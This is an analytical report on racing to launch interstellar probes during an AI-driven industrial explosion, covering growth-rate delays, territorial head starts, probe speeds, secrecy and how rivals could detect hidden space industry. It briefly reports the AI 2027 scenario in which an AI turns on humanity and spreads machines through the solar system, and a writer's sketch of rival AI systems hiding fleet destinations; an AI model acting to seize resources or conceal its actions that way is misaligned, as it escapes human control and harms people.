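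Even forecasters who expect very fast progress expect shortages of resources to limit research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, 300,000 AI researchers each think about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they speed up progress in AI methods only about 50-fold, because they run short of computing power for experiments. Researchers developing a probe would also run short of vacuum chambers, launch pads and test sites.

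A more general objection is that everything turns out harder and slower than people expect. Cotra, who leans the other way, gives the sceptics' main evidence in the 80,000 Hours interview: growth in the richest countries stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. She answers that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so 2% isn't a fixed limit. When sceptics name a particular bottleneck, she finds that it might lower a peak of 1,000% a year but gives no reason to think growth must stop at 2% or even 10%. Her argument is stronger for the whole economy, which can grow without a particular invention, than for a probe, which can't settle anywhere without a working brake.

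### Dates that forecasters have given

Most published dates are for the start of industry in space. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably beat the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. She thought such AI might control enough machinery within another year or two to do all the work of making more of itself, from raw materials to finished chips.

Stone expects construction of a Dyson swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives when Cotra expects, construction would begin between a few years and nearly 30 years later. Stone expects construction to take 20 to 60 years, so the swarm would be finished between 2055 and 2120. The first launch could come long before that, because one probe needs only a tiny part of a swarm.

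MacAskill and Davidson tend to expect faster growth. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. On Forethought's podcast, he and Davidson discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. At that pace, the laser's 21 doublings would take five months, and almost all the delay would come from serial steps. Shulman gives figures for the economy but no date for a probe. In his scenario, as 80,000 Hours describes it, rival economies grow 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings, which is what the faster 500-tonne probe needs.

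*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed timeline. In its scenario, AI surpasses people at every cognitive task in December 2027, and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the ending where the AI turns on humanity, its machines spread through the solar system from 2030. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material to form rings of satellites around the Sun, but the story ends before they reach other stars.

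Those dates require very fast growth. A million robots a month, at 100 kilograms each, is 1.2 million tonnes a year. Reaching a trillion tonnes from there takes about 20 doublings, or 13 if the rest of the industry outweighs the robots a hundredfold. To do that by 2035, industry would have to double every four to six months, whereas the scenario puts the doubling time in 2028 at about a year, or somewhat less with help from the human economy. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that people start to colonise space at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s if the AI turns out well. He also reports that Kokotajlo's own median date for the explosion in AI research had already slipped from 2027 to 2028. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 as of July 2026.

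AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report economic growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and a cap of one doubling a year. If energy use grew as fast as the economy from 2033 and the cap stayed in place, ten doublings would take until at least 2043, and 44 would take until at least 2077.

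In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander sums up the alternative to slowing down as "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033", but he gives no engineering estimate for that date. He says the group moved its ideas about settling space to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers.

These forecasters' dates differ because they make different assumptions about AI's arrival time, the doubling time, and the delay between a design and a working machine, although they largely agree about rockets.

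### Adding up the delay

With a laser launcher and a seed on the Moon, the delay for the slow 500-tonne probe is roughly

delay = invention + delivery and set-up + (21 × doubling time) + trials

The stage lengths below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Two years for invention is the upper end of Cotra's guess for near-light-speed spacecraft. Thirty years is Barlow's few centuries divided by ten, and eight years is a value between the two.

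| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a working seed factory | 2 years | 8 years | 30 years |
| Delivering it and setting up | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| Growing through 21 doublings | 2 years | 21 years | 63 years |
| Trials of the launcher, probe and brake | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| Delay | 6 years | 36 years | 113 years |

The fast case assumes that the industry doubles every month, the middle case every year and the slow case every three years. Some stages could overlap. For instance, builders could develop the brake while the industry grew, and a lunar factory that imported its chips could start growing before anyone had achieved full closure. But the sum includes no time for political delay or for waiting for a faster probe.

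Changing one assumption of the middle case at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Change to the middle case | Delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 36 years |
| Doubling every three years | 78 years |
| Doubling every month | 17 years |
| Accelerating growth | 21 years |
| Invention takes 30 years | 58 years |
| Invention takes 2 years | 30 years |
| Earth sends 100,000 tonnes of factory instead of 100 | 26 years |
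| Payload of 40 tonnes | 32 years |
| A brake as weak as Freitas's | 40 years |
| Launch at 0.5c | 44 years |

The doubling time affects the wait before launch the most. Shortening it from three years to one month cuts the wait by 61 years, whereas varying the invention time across its whole range changes it by 28 years. The payload, the brake and the speed matter much less, because a machine ten times as large takes only three or four more doublings to build.

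Once growth is fast enough, the serial steps account for most of the delay. In the middle case, they take 15 years in total, and growth takes just as long if industry doubles about every eight and a half months. If industry doubled every month, halving the doubling time would save less than a year, whereas halving the time for invention would save four years. Binder's central estimate for an industry redesigned for speed is a doubling every four to eight months. If he is right, and if industry in space can match that pace, research and testing would take longer than growth.

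Trials are the easiest stage to cut, because a launch counts even if the probe cannot stop. Skipping them would shorten the middle case to 31 years. A builder who skipped them could send several different designs at once. If five designs each had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked. But all five would probably rely on the same kind of seed factory, and a hidden flaw in it would make them all fail.

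## How much territory a head start wins

Skipping the trials might bring a first launch forward by five years. Those years are worth something only if no rival overtakes the probe and no rival drives it out of the system it reaches, and both risks depend on how much more industry the leader has by then. If two actors start with equal stocks and grow at the same rate, but one starts earlier, then

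leader's industry / follower's industry = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 3 years | Every year | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.4 | 2 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 2 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 3 years | 2 | 8 | 64 | 69 billion |

The example of 4,096 to 1 comes from Carl Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours. Shulman imagines a state that releases self-copying machinery into space, where it doubles 12 times in a year while other powers are about a year behind. By the time they have similar machines, the first state's robots may already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. Shulman argues that this lead could last indefinitely, even after every state had the same technology, because industry would by then depend on natural resources that the first state held.

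Twelve doublings would turn a 100-tonne seed into about 410,000 tonnes of machines, a tiny fraction of the asteroid belt's mass. The first state would hold the belt only if landing a robot on an asteroid were enough to claim it, or if its machines kept growing until they had used the material. If neither side could keep the other out and both grew until nothing was left, their shares would be in the same ratio as the sizes of their industries. The leader would get two-thirds at 2 to 1, 98.5% at 64 to 1 and 99.98% at 4,096 to 1.

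A follower with a bigger economy can make up part of the gap. Starting with ten times the stock saves 3.3 doublings, which cancels a lead of 3.3 years if industry doubles yearly, but only about 100 days if it doubles monthly. In Stone's version of the Mercury model, a rival who noticed a $500 million swarm project four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

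Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Stone that a one-year head start would be decisive, and concluded that rivals with the same technology would never allow one. At such growth rates, waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replied that a weaker power might still get ahead in space by investing there while others built up industry on Earth. But if Kokotajlo is right, a large lead has to come mainly from technology that rivals don't have.

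Tom Davidson examines how far such a lead could go in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Steady growth wouldn't change the balance between countries. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and would still be eight times as large after a century if both grew at the same rate. Accelerating growth would change the balance, which Davidson illustrates with

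Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. An economy that follows this formula grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the largest pulls away. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other. When the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only two and a half times, and the first has 86% of the total. When the first has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

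Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output. He thinks AI could raise the United States above that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to all the others, it would produce about 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

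No country makes everything it needs. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept that loss, or use the threat of it to get better terms, if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster.

Davidson is least sure about copying. Followers can take a robot apart, train their AI on the leader's, or learn a lot just from hearing that something works. The leader's own companies would help them, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are abroad. If American AI told German workers how to build better robots in German factories, the new robots would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

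Kokotajlo thought this was too cautious, and argued in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that people copy products at human speed. If the leader's technology were advancing 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress, and any product would be out of date before a follower worked out how to make it. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, but Kokotajlo expected their AI to be much worse during the months that mattered.

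They agreed more on what would let an actor outgrow everyone else than on how likely that was. Davidson accepted that an actor could do so if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months. But he doubted that capital could double in under three months so soon after AI's rapid improvement had levelled off. Existing companies might also demand a large share of the gains in return for their help. The Dutch firm ASML, for instance, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines and could wait six months for a second customer.

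Davidson calculates how fast a single company would have to grow to match the rest of the world's productive capital, about $400 trillion, though he would bet against it happening. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would need to double its capital every month. In a later version, the company starts with $250 billion and has about six months, so it would need nearly 11 doublings, averaging 17 days each.

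A larger economy doesn't automatically let a country control others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the United States has an economy 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a large enough lead in technology would probably remove that protection at some point. The objection matters less in space, where a country can claim asteroids or launch probes without ruling anyone, though its rivals could still threaten it at home and demand a share.

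The leader could also take resources in space that nobody owns. If countries claimed these in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of them. That wouldn't increase its share, but Forethought notes that it would make a temporary advantage permanent. A country that briefly produced 90% of world output could still own 90% of the Solar System after everyone else had caught up technologically.

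Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take more than a proportional share. Stone suggests this might happen through competition for sunlight. Solar collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out, so rivals might keep moving their collectors inward until the collectors overheated. Whoever had the most heat-resistant design could end up with most of the light.

### How energy turns into speed

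Once two groups can both launch probes, their resources matter because they determine how fast the probes can travel. Sandberg starts with the simplest race, in which both groups leave from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. The group with more energy wins every target, because it sends a probe of the same mass to each place its rival has chosen and uses its extra energy to make that probe faster.

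A large advantage in energy gives a much smaller advantage in speed. The figures in the table are for a 500-tonne payload with Sandberg's fusion brake and a rival that has only enough energy to reach 10% of light speed.

| Energy compared with the rival's | Speed | Trip to Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1c | 42 years |
| 2 times | 0.13c | 33 years |
| 64 times | 0.31c | 14 years |
| 4,096 times | 0.57c | 7 years |

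A side with 4,096 times as much energy as its rival flies less than six times as fast, partly because it needs more fuel to brake. But it only has to arrive first, and even twice the energy gets it to Proxima nearly nine years earlier.

A poorer group can still win some stars by targeting fewer of them. Suppose the richer group has twice the resources and spreads them evenly over 100 stars, while the poorer group concentrates on ten. The poorer group then spends five times as much per probe at those ten stars and arrives first. If the richer group knew which ten, it could match the spending with half its resources and would win those too, though it would have less left for the other 90. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its choices or make them at random.

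### When a later launch arrives first

A probe can also win by leaving later with a better engine. If the first probe travels a distance L at speed v₁ and the second leaves d years later at speed v₂, the second arrives first when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

With L in light years and speeds as fractions of c, the left side gives the longest wait that the extra speed can repay.

| Distance | 0.11c instead of 0.1c | 0.995c instead of 0.99c |
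|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years | 3.8 years | 8 days |
| 100 light years | 91 years | 6 months |
| 100,000 light years, about the width of the galaxy | 91,000 years | 510 years |

Slow probes are therefore easy to overtake. For a target 100 light years away, a builder who could make a probe 10% faster by waiting 90 years should wait. For probes close to light speed, hardly any delay is worthwhile unless the target is extremely distant. Sandberg finds that for a target a billion light years away, a gain of one billionth of the speed of light would justify waiting a year.

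A builder with no rivals has the same problem, since its own later probes may pass the earlier ones. In A. E. van Vogt's story *Far Centaurus* (1944), a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds people living there who left Earth later in faster ships. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) states the general worry that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will reach the destination sooner and with better equipment, which, taken literally, would mean nobody should ever launch.

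Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that the worry eventually expires. Suppose the trip would take τ₀ years with today's technology and the available speed doubles every h years. A traveller who waits t years arrives after a total of

t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

At first, each year of waiting shortens the trip by more than a year. Later it saves less than a year, so waiting and travel time combined fall to a minimum and then rise. A probe launched when this total is lowest arrives before any launched earlier or later, a result Kennedy repeats in *The Wait Calculation* (2013).

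Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculated when a traveller should leave to arrive as early as possible. If speeds double every h years, the best time to leave is when the trip would take about 1.44h years. For example, if a trip would take 100 years now and speeds double every 15 years, the traveller should wait 33 years and travel for 22, arriving after 55.

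Kennedy's example was a trip to Barnard's star, 6 light years away, with growth of 1.4% a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result as leaving in about 635 years and travelling for 145. Heller gives Kennedy's minimum total as 712 years rather than 780. By Heller's rule, a best trip of 145 years means speed grows about 0.7% a year. Energy growth of 1.4% would produce that, because at these speeds doubling the energy raises the speed only by a factor of 1.4.

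Heller thought even 1.4% annual growth in speed was too slow. Record speeds rose 4.7% a year on average from an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1, doubling every 15 years. If that continued, waiting to launch a faster probe would no longer bring an earlier arrival once the trip took less than about 22 years. Reaching Alpha Centauri in that time requires about 20% of the speed of light.

During an industrial explosion, the energy available for a launch would grow far faster than in either example. The next table applies the wait calculation to the 500-tonne payload with Sandberg's fusion brake, assuming that only energy limits the speed. It starts when the builder first has enough energy to launch the payload to Proxima at 0.1c.

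| Energy doubles every | Best wait | Launch speed | Arrival, counted from the first chance to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 0.1c | 42 years |
| 3 years | 12.5 years | 0.23c | 30.5 years |
| 1 year | 8.8 years | 0.43c | 18.5 years |
| 1 month | 1.9 years | 0.88c | 6.7 years |

The last row is the least realistic because at 0.88c the probe would weigh 52 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel for an engine that nobody knows how to build. But even at the speeds in the slower rows, with yearly doublings, a probe launched at the first chance would reach Proxima more than 23 years after one launched almost nine years later.

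It doesn't matter if a later ship from the same civilisation arrives first. Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's suggestion that people might leave early because others would either be there to welcome them or be following close behind with newer technology. A rival arriving first would matter, because it might claim the whole system.

If two rivals follow the same growth path and each leaves at its own best moment, the leader keeps its original lead at the target. A one-year lead means arriving one year earlier, whether industry doubles yearly or monthly. The extra resources go toward more targets and stronger expeditions.

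### Settling nearby stars first

Another way to overtake a rival with more resources is to collect more on the way. In an example from Sandberg, two groups want to reach a destination 200 light years away. One has 80% of the Solar System's resources and goes straight there at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The other has only enough resources to reach 0.55c, so a direct trip would take about 360 years. If it first settles nearby stars at 0.55c and pools their resources to launch a much faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years.

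Winning requires gathering energy for at least seven years before launch, since a shorter period doesn't yield enough. The launch must also come within 40 years, because the rival arrives after 240 years and even light takes 200 years to cover the distance.

Sandberg's model treats nearby resources as evenly spread through space, at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, but real stars are unevenly spaced. At 0.55c, a probe needs almost eight years to reach Proxima, the nearest star, so after seven years the second group would have gathered nothing. The model also assumes that the group can use new resources immediately. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate that it takes about 40 years to put a newly reached system to use, and a delay that long would take up the whole window in this example. The strategy works much better over millions of light years, where a 40-year delay hardly matters.

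The richer group loses here only because it makes the mistake of not settling the same nearby stars first. It could do that with faster probes, then launch for the distant target with even more energy. Stone's advice to capture the Sun's output before heading for another star follows the same logic on a smaller scale.

### The speed limit and the case for secrecy

Dust, radiation and the difficulty of stopping put a practical limit on a probe's speed. Once every competitor can fly at that limit, whoever launches a week earlier reaches every target a week earlier. A small lead can then decide the whole race if the probes work.

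Probes might fail, and Sandberg thinks this would encourage gambling. A group that can't fly faster than its rival might launch probes with a high chance of failure, hoping that its own survive and the rival's don't. The richer group could take the safe targets and leave the risky ones to the poorer group. Each extra probe would be like another lottery ticket, so a group's chance of winning would depend on how many it could launch.

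Sandberg also concludes that well-informed rivals might all wait until their technology had stopped improving before launching. The richer group would then win by the simple rule of the visible race. A poorer group that foresaw this would therefore have a reason to launch early and in secret.

But the secret would have to last for decades. If the poorer group launched a probe towards Proxima at 0.1c, a rival able to fly at 0.43c could discover the launch 32 years later and still get there first. The poorer group would do better to wait until it could launch a faster probe, and then conceal where the probe was going.

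One writer has explored that option using two rival AI systems from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. If the stronger AI learns where the weaker one's fleet is headed, it can send a faster fleet to the same star, and the weaker one never regains the lead. Otherwise, the weaker AI's fleet might take Wolf 359, about 8 light years from the Sun, while the stronger one takes other stars at similar distances. Each would then have an advantage around its own base, and the two might divide the galaxy in proportions that are hard to predict.

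Ross 128 is a better example than the one given, Ross 154. Ross 128 lies about 4 light years from Wolf 359 and 11 from the Sun, where the stronger side already has its main industry. Ross 154 is slightly closer to Wolf 359 than to one of the stronger side's new stars, but it is even closer to the Sun.

If the weaker side concealed its destination, it could also gain time after arriving. Light from Wolf 359 takes 8 years to reach the Solar System, and an expedition sent in response would take at least another 8, so the new colony would have about 16 years before one could arrive. If its machinery doubled in mass every year, a 500-tonne seed could grow to about 33 million tonnes in that time.

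The stronger side could avoid guessing by sending a probe to each of the 15,000 stars within 100 light years. With a billionth of a Dyson swarm and a launcher that wasted half the energy, it would need just under four years to launch them all, assuming each probe weighed 500 tonnes and travelled at 0.1c. A rival with a hundredth as much energy could put all of it into one probe, send it at about 0.36c and reach a single star first. Concealment can therefore win a weak actor a foothold, but it doesn't stop the stronger side from taking most of the other stars.

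### Holding a system after arrival

So far, this report has counted the first to arrive as the winner. Sandberg assumes this outright and treats claims as inviolable, because an owner under attack could destroy its resources before giving them up. An invader who wanted only those resources would then lose whatever it had used to invade. The threat wouldn't deter an invader with another aim, such as eliminating a rival. Carrying out the threat also requires converting matter into energy on a huge scale, which a seed factory that landed last month couldn't do.

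Stone gives separate answers for developed systems and new arrivals. If both systems have Dyson swarms, Stone guesses that the defender can hold off the attacker with only a fifth of the attacker's resources, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago and, after its weapons arrive, waits another century to learn whether they worked. The defender can surround itself with debris that warns of beams and missiles, move its collectors out of the way, and replace its losses using nearby material and sunlight. The attacker must also send enough craft to occupy whatever survives.

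New arrivals have few of these advantages. Stone expects attack to be strongly favoured for the first 20 years or so in a system, before anyone has built a basic swarm. Stone also doubts the first arrivals would be more than a few years ahead of the second, so the outcome might be close and depend on what each side had sent. These numbers are guesses, since nobody has modelled such a war in detail.

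The formula for turning a lead into industry also applies at the target. If two rivals land equal seeds a year apart and machines double monthly, the first has 4,096 times as much machinery when the second arrives. It has twice as much if they double yearly, and only about 1% more with Freitas's seed, which takes about 52 years to double. A richer follower could overcome the smaller advantages by landing several seeds at once.

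A defender with enough machinery could stop later arrivals before they landed. The writer who imagined the rival AI fleets estimates that about 100 telescopes could watch a system's asteroid belt for ships the size of the Project Daedalus design, and that one nuclear explosion would probably destroy each ship. Small probes would be harder to spot. The first arrivals would also have to build the telescopes and weapons before the second fleet appeared, so the doubling time of their local industry matters as much as their arrival date.

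### Everything, a share or nothing

A head start wins no territory if the builder uses it to launch a slow probe and a rival's faster probe arrives first. With yearly doublings, a builder who sends the 500-tonne payload to Proxima at 0.1c needs a lead of more than 23 years to arrive before a rival who waits for the best moment to launch. With monthly doublings, the builder needs a lead of 35 years. Even a builder who arrives first gains nothing if a stronger fleet arrives soon afterwards and takes the system by force.

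Rivals are likely to end up with proportional shares when they grow at similar rates and neither can shut the other out. If both double every year until they have used up the Solar System's free material, a one-year lead gives the leader two-thirds and the other side one-third. The rivals could also divide the stars if they keep their destinations secret, though the weaker side's share there might be much smaller than its share of resources in the Solar System.

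To win all the territory, the leader must be able to reach every target first and hold it. If both sides start from the same place and their probes travel at the same speed, the side that launches a year earlier reaches every star a year earlier. If industry doubled monthly both at home and at the targets, a one-year lead would also give the leader thousands of times more energy for probes, and thousands of times more machinery in each system by the time a rival landed. At the largest distances, the leader could settle some galaxies that a later rival could no longer reach because of the expansion of the universe.

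If industry doubled only once a year, the same lead would give the leader just twice as much energy and machinery. A rival that secretly put most of its resources into reaching a few stars might then get there first, or arrive a little later with enough machinery to take them.

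## Whether rivals could detect the preparations and stop a launch

A weaker actor that hopes to win a few stars by secrecy has to hide the industry it must first build, as well as the course of its probes. Rivals could notice that industry at several stages.

| Stage | What rivals could see | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and rockets on Earth | Construction, power use, launches | Ordinary industry |
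| Mining on the Moon or an asteroid | Heat, dust, fresh pits | A commercial mine |
| Collectors near the Sun | Heat, glints of sunlight | A power supply for mines or computers |
| Test firings | Laser light, fast test craft | Power beaming or a science mission |
| Launch | Heat from the launcher, direction of flight | A flyby probe |
| Braking burn | Light from the engine, years late | Very little else |

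Rocket launches are the easiest part to see. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) calls launch sites very hard to conceal, and commercial satellites can already photograph details 30 centimetres across. The first flights might not look alarming, though, because rockets already carried about 2,000 tonnes to orbit in 2024. Landing NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed factory would take about 400 tonnes in low Earth orbit, or three flights of SpaceX's Starship at 150 tonnes each. Sending 100,000 tonnes of factory instead would save about ten years if industry doubled yearly, but the roughly 2,700 flights required would be more conspicuous.

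### Heat as a sign of industry

Heat is the most reliable sign of industry away from Earth. Nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat, which a factory in space has to radiate away. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) disputes the claim that advanced machines would be too efficient to give off much heat. Computers need far less energy per calculation than in the 1960s, but the world's computers together use far more power, all of which still turns into heat. A site can avoid shedding heat only by storing the energy for a while or beaming it somewhere else.

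Asteroids give a useful comparison. A dark asteroid absorbs nearly all the sunlight that hits it and radiates the same amount as heat. At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre, so an asteroid d metres wide gives off about

P = 1,361 × πd²/4

watts. For a width of one kilometre, that comes to roughly one gigawatt.

| Heat given off | Width of a dark asteroid with the same output | Example |
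|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 30 metres | A small lunar seed factory |
| 1 gigawatt | 1 km | The same factory after 10 doublings |
| 1 terawatt | 30 km | The same factory after 20 doublings |
| 170 terawatts | 400 km | Lasers for a 500-tonne payload at 0.1c, if half their power becomes heat |
| 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts | 11,000 km | A billionth of a Dyson swarm |

A factory that doubled its power every year would go from resembling a 1-kilometre asteroid to resembling a 30-kilometre one in ten years. Real asteroids don't grow, and only one known near-Earth asteroid, Ganymed, is that large.

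### What telescopes can find now

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun a ten-year survey of the southern sky. It covers the whole area every few nights and sends up to seven million alerts a night about changes, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). In a month and a half of early observing, it found more than 11,000 new asteroids, including 33 near-Earth objects. However, Rubin detects visible light, so it can't tell a warm factory from a cold rock of the same brightness.

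The map of the outer Solar System still has large gaps, so a factory there could escape notice. SLAC's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate* (2026) reports that in October, Rubin's astronomers announced a previously unnoticed object beyond Pluto, a possible dwarf planet that may be among the largest and brightest objects found in that region. But sunlight at Pluto's distance is more than 1,000 times weaker than at Earth, so the factory would need another source of power.

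NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for asteroids by their heat, has not launched yet. JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives June 2028 as the latest.

*The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) specifies how faint an object the telescope must detect, which depends on how brightly background dust glows. By that standard, the telescope could detect a site as far away as the Sun, with surfaces at about 300 K (27 °C), if the site gave off 25 to 60 megawatts of heat. A site in the middle of the asteroid belt would have to give off 150 to 400 megawatts to be detected, and one at Pluto's distance 40 to 95 gigawatts.

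NEO Surveyor will observe in two infrared bands, which helps to estimate an object's temperature. Near Earth's orbit, asteroids are typically at 200 to 300 K, so a factory at 300 K would look much like one. In the asteroid belt, sunlight warms rocks to only about 170 K, so the same factory would look too warm. Comparing infrared and visible brightness may not distinguish a factory from an asteroid. In the simulations in *Visual-band brightnesses of Near Earth Objects that will be discovered* (2024), asteroids with the same infrared brightness vary widely in how much visible light they reflect, so a warm factory could pass for an unusually dark asteroid.

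The factory's apparent size would matter more. By about 2011, surveys had found over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, so a new one would attract attention. But Mainzer and colleagues estimate that astronomers know only about 40% of those over 140 metres. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) projects that this figure will reach 76% after the NEO Surveyor telescope's first five years. An asteroid 140 metres wide gives off about 20 megawatts of heat, so until then, a factory that gave off the same amount could be one of thousands of unknown objects.

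### Hiding the collectors

Jordan Stone thinks a builder could pose as an asteroid mining company for years. A mine needs solar collectors anyway, so the builder could keep adding more beside the asteroid and say they powered the machinery. The collectors might be only about a millimetre thick, and almost invisible from Earth when edge-on. The builder could also choose asteroids on the far side of the Sun. Stone gives this kind of concealment only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long, but thinks a short time might be enough because an early start is so valuable.

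NEO Surveyor will not look within 45 degrees of the Sun, so the far side of the Sun is a good place to hide from it. The telescope will never see an object that shares Earth's orbit but stays on the far half of it, or anything on a circular orbit less than about 0.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, including collectors near Mercury. Asteroids that pass close to the Sun usually travel out again, and according to *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024), the telescope should find nearly all of most types. However, a rival could cover the gap with a telescope on the other side of the Sun. NASA already had two spacecraft observing the Sun's far side in 2011.

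Staying edge-on to Earth is harder than Stone's description suggests, because a collector also has to face the Sun. It can do both only when the directions to the Sun and Earth are at right angles. At other points in its orbit, it has to tilt away from the Sun to stay hidden. A collector close to the Sun would lose about a third of its power over a full orbit this way. The tilt would hide it only from Earth, since a telescope elsewhere would see its face.

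A builder could also try to hide the heat. Radiating a gigawatt of heat at 300 K takes about 2 square kilometres of radiator. Radiators at 100 K would send about 700 times less light into NEO Surveyor's main band, but they would cover about 180 square kilometres and need shade from the Sun. A telescope designed for longer wavelengths could still find them. The builder could instead point warm radiators away from Earth, but this again works only against telescopes in one direction.

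One commenter told Stone that developing the technology quickly would take an effort larger than Apollo, and that such an effort would not be discreet. AI weakens this objection somewhat. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, whereas AI systems in a few data centres might do most of the design work for a space factory, leaving far fewer people who could reveal it. But the builder would still need prototypes, rockets and tests in space, and a failed test could reveal as much as a successful one.

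### Telling a launcher from a mine

Rivals could see this activity and still not know its purpose. In one of Stone's scenarios, transformative AI arrives in 2030 and countries build bases on the Moon. One or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining, and one of them begins turning the material it mines into solar collectors that power more mining. By then it is about five years ahead of everyone else. Stone asks when its control of the Sun's energy became inevitable. Each step looks like ordinary business, so a government that waited for proof of bad intentions might act too late.

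Astronomers who search for alien technology have a similar problem. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests looking for mines by their extra infrared light and marks on the ground. But around other stars, dust from mining may look just like dust from natural collisions, according to work cited in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025). In our own Solar System, a visiting spacecraft could tell a mine from a collision, but it couldn't determine from the pit alone whether the metal was for a power station or a starship.

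The probe's payload might not reveal its destination either, since a seed factory for another star could look much like one for a moon of Jupiter. The launcher would be more distinctive. The 500-tonne payload would need a laser array and a sail each about 35 kilometres wide, or a line of coils 12 times as long as the distance to the Moon. The array could have another use, such as beaming power to mines, but it's hard to think of an ordinary use for a sail that size. Trials of a powerful fusion brake would be another strong clue. These signs appear only when the industry needed for a launch is almost complete, but agreed inspections could reveal its purpose earlier.

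If the payload were small, most of the evidence would be hard to detect. Accelerating Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator and its braking fuel to 10% of light speed with a perfect laser would take about as much energy as a 10-megawatt source supplies in a year. A site collecting that energy over a year would be no brighter than a 100-metre rock, although storing it would take about 330,000 tonnes of today's batteries. The launch would need 100 gigawatts for about an hour. That is the power planned for Breakthrough Starshot, so an array built to send camera chips past Alpha Centauri could send replicators instead. Rivals would have to inspect the pocket-sized payload to tell the difference.

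### What the launch and braking burn would reveal

Rivals could detect a laser launch mainly by its waste heat. As *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) notes, launch beams are generally narrow, so most observers would be outside the beam. But the lasers would shed heat in all directions, and the array for the 500-tonne payload would do so for a year. Light scattered by the sail would also show the probe's direction. A coilgun launch would take only five minutes, but it would release so much power that rivals would almost certainly notice the heat afterwards.

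The braking burn would be much harder to see. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) reports that, according to the engineer Robert Zubrin, visible light from a starship's engine might be detectable for hundreds of light years. *Novel Technosignatures* gives his example of a nuclear-powered ship that radiates 120,000 terawatts and is visible from 300 light years. The 500-tonne payload would need only about 3 terawatts if it braked over four years. By the same standard, it would be visible from about one and a half light years, so observers near the Sun could not see it stop at Proxima Centauri. Braking in a month would raise the power to 160 terawatts and the range to about 11 light years, but observers near the Sun would still see the burn more than four years after it happened.

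### Closing off orbit

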